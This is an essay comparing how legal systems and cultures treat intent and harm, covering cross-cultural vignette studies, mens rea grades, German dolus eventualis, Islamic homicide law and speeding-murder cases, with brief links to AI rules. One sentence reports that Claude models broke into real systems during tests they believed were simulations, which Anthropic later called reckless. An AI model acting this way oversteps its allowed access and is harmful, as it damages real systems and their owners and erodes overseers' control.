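# Intent and Harm Across Legal Systems and Cultures: Do the Concepts Converge?

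## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Intent and harm are the two ideas that people and courts most often use to judge wrongdoing. Intent covers what the wrongdoer was trying to do, what he knew, and what he expected to happen. Harm is the effect on the victim. Societies everywhere have ways of dealing with people who injure others, but they use the two ideas differently, and researchers in law, psychology and anthropology disagree about how fundamental the differences are.

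Suppose a man pours a substance he believes is safe into a village well, but it is an insecticide, and people who drink the water fall ill. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) put a version of this story to people in ten societies. In Los Angeles, most people thought that the man meant no harm and that this largely excused him. The Hadza and the Himba, two African peoples, condemned the accidental poisoning about as harshly as a deliberate one. Clark Barrett, who led the study, told Live Science (*Right or Wrong?*) that people said things like "you should not be so careless". They may well have accepted that the man meant no harm but thought this did little to excuse him.

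People may also disagree about what counts as harm. The harm seems clear when villagers fall ill, but suppose nobody drinks the water and they spend a month hauling buckets from the next valley. Or suppose nobody is ill or inconvenienced, but the villagers regard the well as defiled. An English judge, a village elder and an economist may disagree about which of these is a harm and how bad it was. Someone who counts the sick could rank the poisoning quite differently against, say, a deliberate theft than someone who cares most about the abuse of a shared water source.

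Anyone who instructs an AI system to avoid intentional harm faces the same questions. One of OpenAI's goals in *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to prevent its models from causing "serious harm to users or others". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is more detailed. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The prohibitions apply mainly where Claude would be "knowingly and intentionally" doing the forbidden thing, or thinks it quite likely that it would be. Anthropic explains that a model that unknowingly contributed to a pandemic would not have broken the rule. Outside the prohibitions, the model has to weigh harms against benefits, considering severity, reversibility, consent, the number of people affected and its own share of the responsibility.

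The constitution also states a principle that nearly decides the well case. Anthropic writes that a model behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible interpretation of its information, "even if that information later proves false". This is roughly the answer people in Los Angeles gave, and it may be right, but people in several of the ten societies answered differently.

An instruction of this kind presupposes that "intentional" and "harm" each have a definite meaning. Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans was nearly impossible to program by traditional means because, as Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) puts it, "harm" is ill-defined. Language models learn the word from human usage, but that doesn't settle whose usage they should follow. A writer in Lawfare similarly questions how far the framework in Anthropic's document applies when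 Claude's users hold radically different values. Something like the well case has also happened in practice. Claude models broke into real systems during tests that they had described as simulations, which Anthropic first attributed to mistaken belief and, after a fuller investigation, called reckless.

### Four levels of difference

Two societies that disagree about the man at the well can disagree at any of four levels.

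| Level | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether people have the distinction at all | One legal system has a separate category for a killer who foresees a possible death and accepts it; another has no such category |
| Border | Where the line between two categories falls | One court treats a death that the killer foresaw as certain as an intended death; another does not |
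| Weight | How much the distinction changes the verdict | Two villages agree that the poisoning was an accident; one forgives the man and the other banishes him |
| Application | How people fit the category to the facts | Where water is scarce, putting anything at all into a well may look careless; elsewhere it may pass for an honest mistake |

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) gives the example about scarce water, which shows why the levels need separating. A Hadza respondent who gives the accidental poisoning the worst mark on the scale might think that accidents excuse nothing, which would be a difference of weight. Or he might think that honest mistakes do excuse, but that nobody makes an honest mistake with a well. The remark about carelessness fits the second reading better. If that reading is correct, he and the respondent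 in Los Angeles hold much the same principle and disagree about what a prudent person does near drinking water. An outsider could learn what prudence requires there from facts about the local water supply, without learning a new concept of intent.

A society may disregard intent for one kind of wrong and still distinguish accidental from deliberate harm, so an observer who sees only that kind can easily conclude that the distinction is missing. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe such a case in Madagascar. When someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken, people settle an accident with an apology and restitution, but take a deliberate act to a village assembly. The same people hold that incest brings catastrophe whether or not the couple knew they were kin, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Barrett and Saxe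 think this pattern is general. They consider the proposal that reading other people's minds is a cultural invention, like the bicycle, which some societies never acquired, and they find no evidence of a society that disregards mental states altogether.

Even people who share a language and a legal training often disagree about the border between knowledge and intention. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, report that some legal theorists count every consequence that a person knows will follow as intended, while others separate knowledge sharply from intention. Both groups have a concept of knowledge and a concept of intention. Malle and Nelson also distinguish defining a mental state from working out, from behaviour and circumstances, whether a particular defendant was in it, which a jury can get wrong even with a perfect definition.

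Psychologists measure how much weight people give to intent by changing an act from accidental to deliberate and seeing how far their judgement shifts. The size of that shift is usually called intent weighting. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, add that observers differ both in how much evidence about a wrongdoer's mind they look for and in how much they let it count. A low intent weighting could therefore come from seeking little evidence or from giving it little weight.

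The levels are not fully separate. Where judges must follow earlier rulings, many decisions about what counts as careless on particular facts can eventually move the boundary of carelessness itself. But most disagreements in law and moral psychology are easier to understand once one identifies which level they concern.

### Three senses of convergence

Convergence means reaching the same result from different starting points, and that result can be a concept, a ranking or a verdict. Societies converge on a concept when they draw the same distinction in roughly the same place. They converge on a ranking when they put the same cases in the same order, from worst to least bad. They converge on a verdict when they give the same answer about a particular case, such as whether the man must pay.

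People can share a concept and still rank acts differently. Two villages can both distinguish accidents from intentional acts but disagree about whether poisoning a well by accident is worse than stealing a bag on purpose.

Two communities can also rank acts in the same order and still reach different verdicts. Suppose an upper and a lower village score three poisoners from 0 (blameless) to 10. The upper village gives the deliberate poisoner 10, the careless one 8 and the honestly mistaken one 6. The lower village gives them 10, 4 and 1. The order is the same, but if both villages banish anyone who scores 5 or more, the upper village banishes all three men and the lower village banishes only the deliberate poisoner.

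Inferring concepts from verdicts is no safer. Two courts might both order the man to compensate the sick, one because he should have read the label and the other because anyone who puts a substance in a well is responsible for the result. The evidence from the ten societies raises the same difficulty. Barrett and colleagues found that people in all ten judged a man who punched an attacker in self-defence less harshly than one who punched without excuse. Barrett and Saxe take this as a sign that none of the ten disregarded mental states altogether. That may be right, but the attacker in the story has a knife that any bystander could see, so a person could excuse the punch without considering what the man who threw it believed.

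Even if a trait is universal, its cause is still an open question. *Cultural Universals* (Singh, 2025) notes that traits found in every known population can reveal shared psychological capacities, but may also partly reflect shared environmental constraints.

All this affects what an AI system should learn. A system trained to match verdicts could do well by learning which outcomes people punish, but fail when the outcome doesn't match the intention. A system that understands the concepts very well could still misjudge how much a given community excuses accidents. Philosophers' arguments from disagreement, which conclude from people's differences that there is nothing for them to be right about, also depend on which kind of convergence is missing.

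### The legal vocabulary

Common law is the tradition of England and most of its former colonies, in which judges' past decisions bind later courts. Civil law is the tradition of continental Europe and the many countries that adopted its models, in which a written code is the main source of law. Lawyers also use "civil law" to mean private law as opposed to criminal law, and Kupfer and colleagues use it that way. Criminal law covers wrongs that the state prosecutes and punishes. Tort covers civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which the victim can claim compensation. Protected interests are the things, such as life, health and property, whose injury the courts will compensate.

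Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that the law requires before an act counts as a given crime. The man at the well can illustrate the main kinds:

- He wants the villagers dead. He acts with purpose, or direct intent.
- He wants only to kill a rival's cattle, and is practically certain that villagers will drink the water and die. He has oblique intent towards their deaths.
- He sees that villagers might die, accepts it and goes ahead. A civil-law court may find *dolus eventualis*, which counts as a form of intent.
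- He knows that he is taking a substantial and unjustified risk with their lives. This is recklessness, and a common-law court would probably put the previous man here too.
- The danger never crosses his mind, though a reasonable person would have checked the label. This is negligence.

Under strict liability a court can skip the whole list, because he is responsible for the illness without proof of intent or carelessness.

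Criminal punishment generally follows this order, with intentional wrongs punished most severely and pure accidents usually not at all. Unlike the kinds above it, negligence need not involve any particular state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues point out that English courts can hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, however hard the learner is trying.

### Legal doctrine, experiments and ethnography

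Evidence about all this comes from three main sources, and they are good at different things.

Legal doctrine, meaning the rules in statutes, judgments and commentaries, is the most explicit source of evidence. Lawyers have argued over borders for centuries and written down the results, and no source is better for questions of availability and border. Doctrine is a weaker guide to what ordinary people think, because lawmakers have practical reasons for their rules. For example, one defence of strict liability for building-code and traffic violations is that collecting evidence about each offender's state of mind would cost too much when the penalty is a small fine. Such a rule does not show that its makers thought intent morally irrelevant.

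It is also unclear whether the legal terms have settled meanings. The legal scholar Nicola Lacey, whom Malle and Nelson discuss, doubts that most mens rea terms rest on a widely shared understanding, and points to juries that keep asking judges what "intention" means. Malle and Nelson answer that confusion in a courtroom is poor evidence of confusion in ordinary speech. Their reply seems fair, but it means accepting that the legal meaning of the word may have diverged from the everyday one.

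Another weakness of comparing legal systems is that they are not independent of one another. Empires exported their codes, and governments copied them. When two countries define murder alike, one may have borrowed the definition from the other rather than arrived at it independently. Kupfer and colleagues note that systematic, quantitative mapping of mental-state requirements is still limited, especially outside the Anglo-American world.

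In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions of a very short story, changing one feature at a time. They give the versions to different people or in different combinations, and compare the ratings. The standard design crosses a neutral or bad intention with a neutral or bad outcome, which gives four conditions: no harm, accidental harm, attempted harm and completed harm. *Which Matters More*, a 2025 study of blame and praise, used this design on eight stories, including one about insecticide. Vignettes are the best instrument for measuring how much weight people give to intention and outcome, because neighbouring versions differ in only one feature, so any difference in ratings must come from that feature.

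For a long time researchers gave these stories mostly to people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *The Weirdest People in the World*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009) asked how far findings from American university students apply to people in general. Barrett and colleagues designed their study partly in response. They studied eight small-scale societies, where kinship organises much of daily life, along with Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. The 322 participants heard stories about a blow, a theft, a poisoned well and a broken food taboo. They rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, what others would think of the man who did it and whether he deserved punishment or reward.

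The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected sharply to the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a 2016 post on the Cognition and Culture site. He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" have similar enough meanings everywhere for the scores to be compared. People on Yasawa, a Fijian island, had rated every act about equally mildly, whether or not it was deliberate. Sperber thought it more plausible that they considered pointing to the middle of the scale the proper way to answer than that intent made no difference to them. The theft story also took place among strangers, while on Yasawa nearly everyone knows everyone.

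Barrett acknowledged in his reply that "some, much, or all" of the variation might lie in how people interpreted the scenarios. He said the study had deliberately traded depth for breadth, and that its data were valuable even before anyone could explain the pattern. That is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but without further evidence we cannot attribute a gap between two societies' ratings to weight rather than to application or translation.

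Vignettes also spare participants from having to work out what someone believed, as real judges must. The story states that the man believed the substance was safe. In a real village, he would say so, and his neighbours would have to decide whether to believe him.

Ethnography, the study of a community through long residence in it, picks up what the other two sources miss. Ethnographers watch real disputes, hear the reasons people give each other, and can notice when conduct departs from a professed rule. In parts of the Pacific, for example, people hold that one cannot or should not say what others are thinking, a norm that anthropologists call opacity of mind. The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea hold this view, yet their parents and young children talk about lying and deceit far more than comparable North American families do, according to fieldwork that Barrett and Saxe review. A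 questionnaire about the norm alone would not have revealed these conversations.

However, ethnographers cannot rerun a dispute with one fact changed, and they did not all record the same things. When one team searched an archive of ethnographies covering 146 societies for rules that punish or demand compensation regardless of intent, it found relevant information for only 38. Sperber proposed that anthropologists at several field sites answer the same few questions, such as whether people judge any harmful act the same way whether it is deliberate or accidental, using local knowledge and experiments adapted to each place. He expected any numerical comparison between the sites to be very rough at best.

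## Intention, foresight and risk-taking in criminal law

Criminal law grades killings mainly by whether the killer wanted the death and how likely he thought it was. Someone who shoots a rival to be rid of him wants the death, while a driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't want anybody to die but may know that somebody could. Legal systems largely agree about people who want a death and about people who never notice the danger they create. They disagree mostly about people who see that someone might die, would rather nobody did, and go ahead anyway.

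### Common-law grades of fault

The tidiest definitions are in the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and Scott England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviewed the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions it influenced. Section 2.02 has four grades. For a result such as death, they are:

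- *Purposely*: causing the death is the person's conscious object.
- *Knowingly*: he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- *Recklessly*: he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, which is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.
- *Negligently*: he should be aware of such a risk, and his failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

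The risk must be "unjustifiable", so the definitions do not cover a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Criminal negligence must also be "gross", a higher standard than usually applies in a claim for compensation, so ordinary lapses of attention do not qualify. The grades are nested, so proof of knowledge or purpose also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. If the definition of a crime names no grade, the prosecution must generally prove at least recklessness.

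Courts apply the grades separately to each element of a crime. A hunter who fires at a shape in the bushes shoots on purpose, but he may be only reckless about whether the shape is a person.

In the Model Penal Code, "intentionally" means "purposely". Someone who knows that his act will kill, but has another aim, therefore kills knowingly and not intentionally. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *§ 302. General requirements of culpability* keeps the code's definition of "purposely" but uses the word "intentionally" instead. The distinction between purpose and knowledge rarely decides a murder case under the code itself, because its definition of murder covers both kinds of killing.

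English judges have defined intention case by case, and their definition has changed considerably. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and for decades the courts disagreed about whether someone who merely foresaw such harm intended it. Lord Steyn reviewed the history in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court. In 1960 the House ruled that a man who drove off with a policeman clinging to his car had committed murder. It attributed to him whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, a rule that Parliament reversed in 1967. In 1974 the House upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. The three judges in the majority each used a different test. One required foresight that serious harm was highly probable, another that it was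 probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it.

In a fit of anger, Woollin fractured the skull of his baby son, who was three months old, by throwing him against something hard. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. According to a published summary of *Regina v Woollin* (1998), the test it approved requires that the harm was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

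Courts have still not quite settled whether foresight of a virtually certain result is intention by definition or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn's statement that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result" sounds like a definition. But under the approved direction, jurors may "find" intention in such cases, which leaves them some room to decline. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), about young men who threw a non-swimmer off a bridge, the Court of Appeal treated such foresight as evidence of intention, but added that there was little difference between the two readings.

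### Civil-law and international definitions

German lawyers recognise three forms of intent. A person has direct intent of the first degree if he aims at the result, and of the second degree if he knows that it will follow, which corresponds to English oblique intent. The third form is *dolus eventualis*. The German criminal code doesn't define any of them, so the courts have had to. Under the test that Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH, 2018), applied to a fatal street race in Berlin, a person has *dolus eventualis* towards a death if he recognises it as a possible and not entirely remote consequence, and approves of it or at least resigns himself to it for the sake of his goal. He may be indifferent to the death, or even dislike the idea. If he recognises the same possibility but trusts, seriously and not just vaguely, that nobody will die, he is only consciously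 negligent.

Some legislatures have written a similar test into their codes. Under Article 12 of Switzerland's *Code pénal suisse* (1937), it is enough for intention that a person considers the offence possible and accepts it should it happen. China's Criminal Law distinguishes intention from negligence in nearly the same way. Under Article 14, a crime is intentional if the person knows that his act will have harmful consequences for society and either hopes for them or lets them happen. Chinese lawyers call the second case "indirect intent". Under Article 15, a crime is negligent if the person should have foreseen the consequences and carelessly failed to, or if he did foresee them but too readily believed that he could avoid them.

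French law has no equivalent of this extended intent. *Code pénal, Article 121-3*, whose present wording dates from 2000, generally requires an intention to commit the crime. For offences below the most serious class, the legislature may also punish carelessness or the deliberate endangerment of others. The article doesn't define intention, but when someone accepts the risk of a death and causes it, French courts generally treat this as involuntary killing with deliberate endangerment rather than intentional killing.

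Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person can normally be convicted of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity only if they acted with both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

### The classes of homicide in Islamic law

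Classical Muslim jurists started from the Qur'an, which deals with mistaken and deliberate killing in verses 4:92–93, and from reports of the Prophet's rulings. Most schools of law recognise three classes of homicide. In intentional homicide (*ʿamd*), the killer attacks the victim with something that normally kills. In quasi-intentional homicide (*shibh al-ʿamd*), he means to strike the victim but uses something that normally doesn't kill, such as a whip or a light stick. In mistaken homicide (*khataʾ*), he doesn't mean to strike the victim, as when a hunter shoots at a deer and hits a man.

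After an intentional killing, the victim's family may demand the killer's death in retaliation (*qisas*), accept compensation or forgive him. For the other classes of killing, the family is owed blood money (*diya*), at a higher rate if the killer meant to strike the victim. Most jurists make the killer's male relatives pay it.

The weapon matters because jurists regarded intention as hidden and wanted an outward sign of it. Someone who attacks another man with a sword presumably wants him dead. The jurists disagreed about which objects were a good enough sign. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, generally required something that cuts or pierces, so he classed battering a man to death with a large rock as only quasi-intentional. His pupils Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani thought that anything that normally kills should count as a sign of intention.

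Jurists of the Maliki school, which predominates in North and West Africa, generally reject the middle category between intentional and mistaken killing, arguing that the Qur'an mentions only intention and mistake. In their view, a man who strikes another in hostility and kills him has killed intentionally, even if he used a light stick. English law is fairly similar in that murder also covers attackers who never meant to kill, although they must have meant to cause serious injury.

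Iran wrote the three classes into modern statute in its Islamic Penal Code of 2013. Under Article 290, a killing is intentional if the killer wanted the death, whatever means he used. It is also intentional if he deliberately did something that normally kills and knew that it does, even if he didn't want anyone to die. An act that is harmless to most people also counts if he knew that this victim was too old, ill or weak to survive it. When a normally lethal act causes a death, the court generally presumes that the killer knew it was lethal unless he proves otherwise.

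Woollin might well have been guilty of intentional killing under these rules, since a baby's weakness is obvious, although Iranian law exempts a father from retaliation for killing his own child. The middle category, quasi-intentional homicide, has also grown. Under Article 291 it includes deaths from carelessness, so a negligent driver who never meant to touch anyone can be guilty of it.

### A bomb on an aircraft

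Lawyers often test these definitions on a hypothetical man who insures cargo, hides a time bomb in it and sends it by air to claim the insurance money when the plane explodes. He has nothing against the crew and would be pleased if they survived, but he knows that they won't.

Every system described here treats a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that deaths are virtually certain, like a deliberate killer, though on different grounds. Under the Model Penal Code he kills knowingly, which is enough for murder. In England the jury can find that he intended the deaths because they were virtually certain and he knew it. A German court would find direct intent of the second degree. French writers generally regard a consequence that someone knows to be inevitable as intended. An Iranian court would point out that bombs on aircraft normally kill, and that he knew this. Chinese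 scholars disagree about whether someone who is certain of the deaths can merely let them happen or must have direct intent, but Article 14 covers him on either view. He would also meet the Rome Statute's definition of intent, although an insurance fraud would not normally come before the ICC.

The agreement weakens if the bomb has a fuse that fails half the time. The deaths are then certain only if the bomb works, so on a literal reading the bomber no longer knows that his conduct is practically certain to kill. He is therefore reckless under the Model Penal Code, and in England he may not count as intending the deaths. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed asking whether the deaths would be certain if his plan succeeded. German, Swiss and Chinese judges wouldn't need this test, because under their law a man who accepts a fifty per cent chance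 of killing the crew already has a form of intent.

Someone who plants the same faulty bomb because he wants the pilot dead intends to kill, even though the bomb is unlikely to work. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 guidance on answering questions in the book*, a teaching guide to a criminal law textbook, explains that a man who tries to poison his victim intends to kill her even if he thinks his plan is unlikely to work. If two people plant identical bombs with the same expectations, desire can therefore determine which of them intends to kill, unless the law can treat accepting a death as intending it.

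Lord Steyn acknowledged a related gap in *Woollin*. A terrorist may not think it virtually certain that his bomb will kill the officer sent to defuse it, and so may escape a murder conviction. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

### Accepting a risk or merely running it

German scholars have argued for well over a century about how to distinguish *dolus eventualis* from conscious negligence. Cognitive theories base the distinction on what the person knew. Under the simplest version, a person acts intentionally if he sees a concrete possibility of death and acts anyway. Under others, he must think death probable. Ingeborg Puppe, who commented on the Berlin case in *Mordvorwurf bei illegalem Autorennen* (2020), has long argued for a more objective version, in which a person acts intentionally if he knowingly creates a danger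 so great that a reasonable person would create it only if he accepted the result.

In volitional theories, the answer depends on the person's attitude to the death he foresees. Reinhard Frank, a German jurist of the early twentieth century, proposed asking whether the person would still have acted if he had been certain that the death would follow. The courts require less. In a case the BGH decided in 1955, two robbers had decided against strangling their victim with a leather strap because it might kill him, and chose a sandbag instead. The sandbag didn't work, so they used the strap, and he died. They hadn't wanted him dead, but the BGH held that they had "approved" his death in the legal sense because they went ahead after the safer method failed.

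The best argument for looking at attitude is that it explains why intentional killing is worse. Someone who resigns himself to a death has decided that his goal is worth another person's life, whereas someone who honestly expects everybody to survive has made a mistake about the danger. A court that applies a purely cognitive test can also punish a nervous driver who imagines every possible accident more harshly than a thoughtless driver. But optimism doesn't make the victim any safer, and a court can't observe it. The easiest way to prove that someone accepted a death is to show how dangerous his conduct was and that he knew it, and a cognitive theorist would use the same evidence.

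Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men, called H. and N. in the judgments, raced their cars along the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street in Berlin. H. drove through the last red light at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50, and hit a car crossing on green. Its driver died at the scene. In 2017 a Berlin court convicted both men of murder. According to Bautze's *Am Limit*, this was the first time a German court had convicted racers of murder rather than negligent killing.

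The BGH quashed the convictions in 2018. The trial judges had found that the men accepted a death "at the latest" when they entered the crossing, but that by then neither could avoid the crash. An intention that someone forms after his last chance to act differently can't make the killing intentional. The trial judges had also assumed that drivers of such cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle and ignore any danger to themselves. The BGH rejected this generalisation. If a man realises that a crash could injure him too, this can be evidence that he trusted it wouldn't happen.

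A second trial ended in two more murder convictions, and this time the BGH (2020) upheld the one against H. The new trial court placed his decision earlier, about 250 metres before the crossing, when he could still have braked but would have lost the race. He knew that buildings hid the side street and that he would see a crossing car too late to react. He expected to come away with minor injuries, because the front of his modern car would hit the weaker side of another. A collision with a lorry might have been far worse for him, but he hadn't expected lorries. The BGH held that the only relevant kind of accident was the one he foresaw and that then happened. A driver can accept one kind of crash while trusting that a more dangerous kind won't occur.

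Two points in the defence's favour were harder to answer. The first was that H. had told a psychologist he could see for kilometres ahead at night and could always stop or swerve. The BGH criticised the trial court for dismissing this too readily, but concluded that it made no difference, because H. knew he had given up the ability to react and so had no basis for trusting his skill. The second was that a crash would have lost him the race, which suggests that he hoped to avoid one. The trial court thought he was so determined to win that he was indifferent to the other consequences, and the BGH found no legal error in that.

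This reasoning makes the attitude test partly a test of reasonableness. A driver's irrational confidence in their own driving can apparently count as trust in some cases, but not if the driver knows the facts that make it groundless. This may be the right result, but it brings German law closer to the cognitive theories than the official wording suggests.

N. won his appeal because agreeing to race did not amount to agreeing to kill. A Berlin court later sentenced him to thirteen years for attempted murder. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that H.'s conviction did not breach the requirement of legal certainty, according to the headnotes published with *2 BvR 1404/20* in the online law journal HRRS.

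Other speeding cases also turned on their particular facts. In *Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr* (2018), decided the same day it quashed the first Berlin verdict, the BGH upheld a Bremen court's judgment that a motorcyclist who had killed a pedestrian was guilty only of negligent killing. He had reached 150 km/h in a 50 km/h zone (Safferling, 2018, *Der Motorrad Raser*). The first speeding driver whose murder conviction the BGH upheld was fleeing rather than racing. According to *Mord im Straßenverkehr* (Safferling, 2019), a chance of escape mattered more to him than certain survival, so the danger to himself was poor evidence that he trusted in a safe outcome.

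German appeal courts also have to accept the trial judges' view of the evidence unless the judges made a legal error, even if another view would have been more natural. Two trial courts could therefore reach different verdicts on very similar facts, and both verdicts could survive an appeal. The difference would come from how the courts applied the test, not from the concept itself.

South African courts use almost the same test as the BGH. The athlete Oscar Pistorius killed Reeva Steenkamp in 2013 by firing four shots through a locked toilet door at his home. The trial judge accepted that he might have mistaken her for an intruder, and convicted him of culpable homicide, which is negligent killing. In *Director of Public Prosecutions, Gauteng v Pistorius* (2015), the Supreme Court of Appeal replaced this with a conviction for murder by *dolus eventualis*. The court explained that a person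 has this form of intent if he foresees that death is possible, even if he doesn't think it probable, and reconciles himself to it, "gambling" with the victim's life.

The appeal judges found several errors in the trial court's reasoning. It had asked what Pistorius could reasonably have foreseen, which is a question about negligence, when it should have asked what he did foresee. It had relied on his statement that he would have aimed higher if he had wanted to kill, which is relevant only to direct intent. It had also asked whether he knew that Steenkamp was behind the door, although a person who bombs a crowd intends to kill people without knowing who they are. The cubicle was tiny, anyone inside had nowhere to hide, and he had used ammunition designed to cause devastating wounds. The judges concluded from these facts that he must have foreseen a death, and therefore that he did foresee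 one.

That last step is common, and perhaps unavoidable, but it is a weak point in any subjective test. "He must have foreseen it" is close to "anyone would have foreseen it", which is the objective standard the court had just rejected. South African judges sometimes refuse to take the step. In *Van Schalkwyk v The State* (2016), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that a man who had struck another across the chest with a hay hook, piercing his heart, should not have been convicted of murder by *dolus eventualis*.

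Judges at the International Criminal Court disagreed about the same border. In 2007 one chamber, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, read Article 30 of the Rome Statute as including *dolus eventualis*. Two years later, another chamber rejected that reading in its *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), on the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had fought in the Central African Republic. The judges in *Bemba* relied on the treaty's use of the word "will". They reasoned that if the drafters had wanted to include possible consequences, they could have written that a consequence "may" or "might" occur. They took the treaty to require virtual certainty, and cited *Woollin* in support. The Appeals Chamber adopted the same standard in Lubanga's appeal in 2014.

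The textual argument seems strong. But the judges in *Bemba* also noted that lawyers generally treat *dolus eventualis* and common-law recklessness as equivalent, and the two are only roughly so. A driver who sees a large and unjustifiable risk, but seriously trusts that he can avoid the accident, is reckless in the American sense but only negligent in the German one. Someone who accepts a fairly small chance of killing may have *dolus eventualis*, although the risk is arguably not substantial enough for recklessness. The two categories overlap heavily because most people who accept that they may kill someone are also taking a large risk.

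### One driver in seven legal systems

Suppose a sober, licensed driver with no criminal record races a friend through a city at 130 km/h, where the limit is 50. He sees a red light ahead and realises he might hit a crossing car and kill someone. He hopes the road will be clear, keeps accelerating, and kills another driver.

In several countries, the outcome depends on whether the driver seriously trusts that nothing will happen or merely prefers that it didn't and is prepared to accept the result if it does. Where the law distinguishes between these attitudes, the table gives both outcomes. The sentences listed are those available for the offence, not predictions for this driver.

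| System | Fault category | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Recklessness | Manslaughter | Up to 10 years |
| | Recklessness with extreme indifference to human life | Murder | Up to life |
| England and Wales | Dangerous driving, judged by the standard of a competent driver | Causing death by dangerous driving | Up to life; guideline range of 8–18 years for the most serious cases |
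| Germany | Conscious negligence about the death | Illegal racing causing death | 1–10 years |
| | *Dolus eventualis* | Murder if, for example, the motive is especially base; otherwise intentional homicide | Life for murder; normally 5–15 years for intentional homicide |
| France | Deliberate breach of safety rules, without intent to kill | Road homicide | Up to 7 years; up to 10 with two aggravating circumstances |
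| South Africa | Negligence | Culpable homicide | No fixed range |
| | *Dolus eventualis* | Murder | Normally at least 15 years, unless there are compelling reasons for less |
| China | Negligence through overconfidence | Causing a traffic casualty | Up to 3 years; 3–7 in especially serious cases |
| | Indirect intent | Endangering public safety by dangerous means | 10 years to life, or death |
| Iran | Fault without intent | Quasi-intentional homicide | Blood money and 6 months to 3 years |
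| | Knowledge that the act normally kills | Intentional homicide | Retaliation, unless the family forgives or settles |

English prosecutors could also charge manslaughter, but a murder charge would be unrealistic because a death at the crossing was far from virtually certain. In France, running the light and exceeding the limit by more than 30 km/h would probably count as two aggravating circumstances, giving a maximum sentence of ten years. In Iran, a conviction for intentional homicide would depend on whether driving like this "normally" kills. Most drivers who run a red light don't kill anyone, so a court would probably choose the lesser offence.

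South African judges have decided a similar case. In 2010 a driver taking fourteen children to school near Cape Town overtook a line of cars waiting at a level crossing, and a train hit his minibus, killing ten of the children. The trial court convicted him of murder. In *Humphreys* (2013), the Supreme Court of Appeal accepted that he had foreseen a fatal collision, but not that he had reconciled himself to it, because he had managed the same manoeuvre before and nothing suggested that he was indifferent to his own death. The court replaced the murder conviction with one for culpable homicide and sentenced him to eight years in prison. The driver in the example might be treated the same way, although H.'s case suggests that German judges would put more weight on how well his own car protected him.

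By contrast, Chinese courts have found intent in some notorious cases. In 2009 a court in Sichuan sentenced Sun Weiming, who had killed four people while driving drunk and without a licence, to life imprisonment for endangering public safety. The court reasoned that he had let the deaths happen. If it had found him merely overconfident, he would have been convicted of the ordinary traffic offence and faced a few years in prison.

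### Concept, label and penalty

All these systems count a killing among the gravest if the killer aimed to cause death, and usually also if he knew that death was certain. They all treat someone who failed to notice a danger more leniently. This agreement is impressive given their different histories, though several of the codes share origins.

Legal systems differ on when someone who foresaw a possible death counts as having intended it. English and ICC judges decide by probability and require near certainty. German, Swiss, South African and Chinese lawyers consider the person's attitude, so they can find intent when death was much less likely. Islamic jurists traditionally looked at the weapon, and Iran's legislators kept that approach but added a requirement of knowledge.

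Part of this difference is conceptual. A German judge must ask whether the driver accepted the death or trusted that it wouldn't happen, while the American definition of recklessness doesn't require an answer. But an American jury asks something similar when it considers whether a reckless driver showed "extreme indifference" to human life, and under the Model Penal Code the answer can turn manslaughter into murder. Both traditions seem to have the category but use it differently.

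Other differences are only in the label. The bomber kills intentionally in England and knowingly under the Model Penal Code, but he is a murderer under both. A recent French reform is a clearer case. Families of people killed on the road objected to the term "involuntary homicide" because the drivers had often broken the law on purpose. In 2025 France's parliament responded with the *Loi no 2025-622 du 9 juillet 2025 créant l’homicide routier*, which renamed the aggravated form of the offence "road homicide". The sponsors' aim was symbolic, and the new article still covers only drivers who kill without intending to. According to the Sénat's summary, *L’essentiel sur… la proposition de loi créant l’homicide routier*, the reform preserved both the way the offence is characterised and the penalties, although legislators did lengthen the list of aggravating circumstances.

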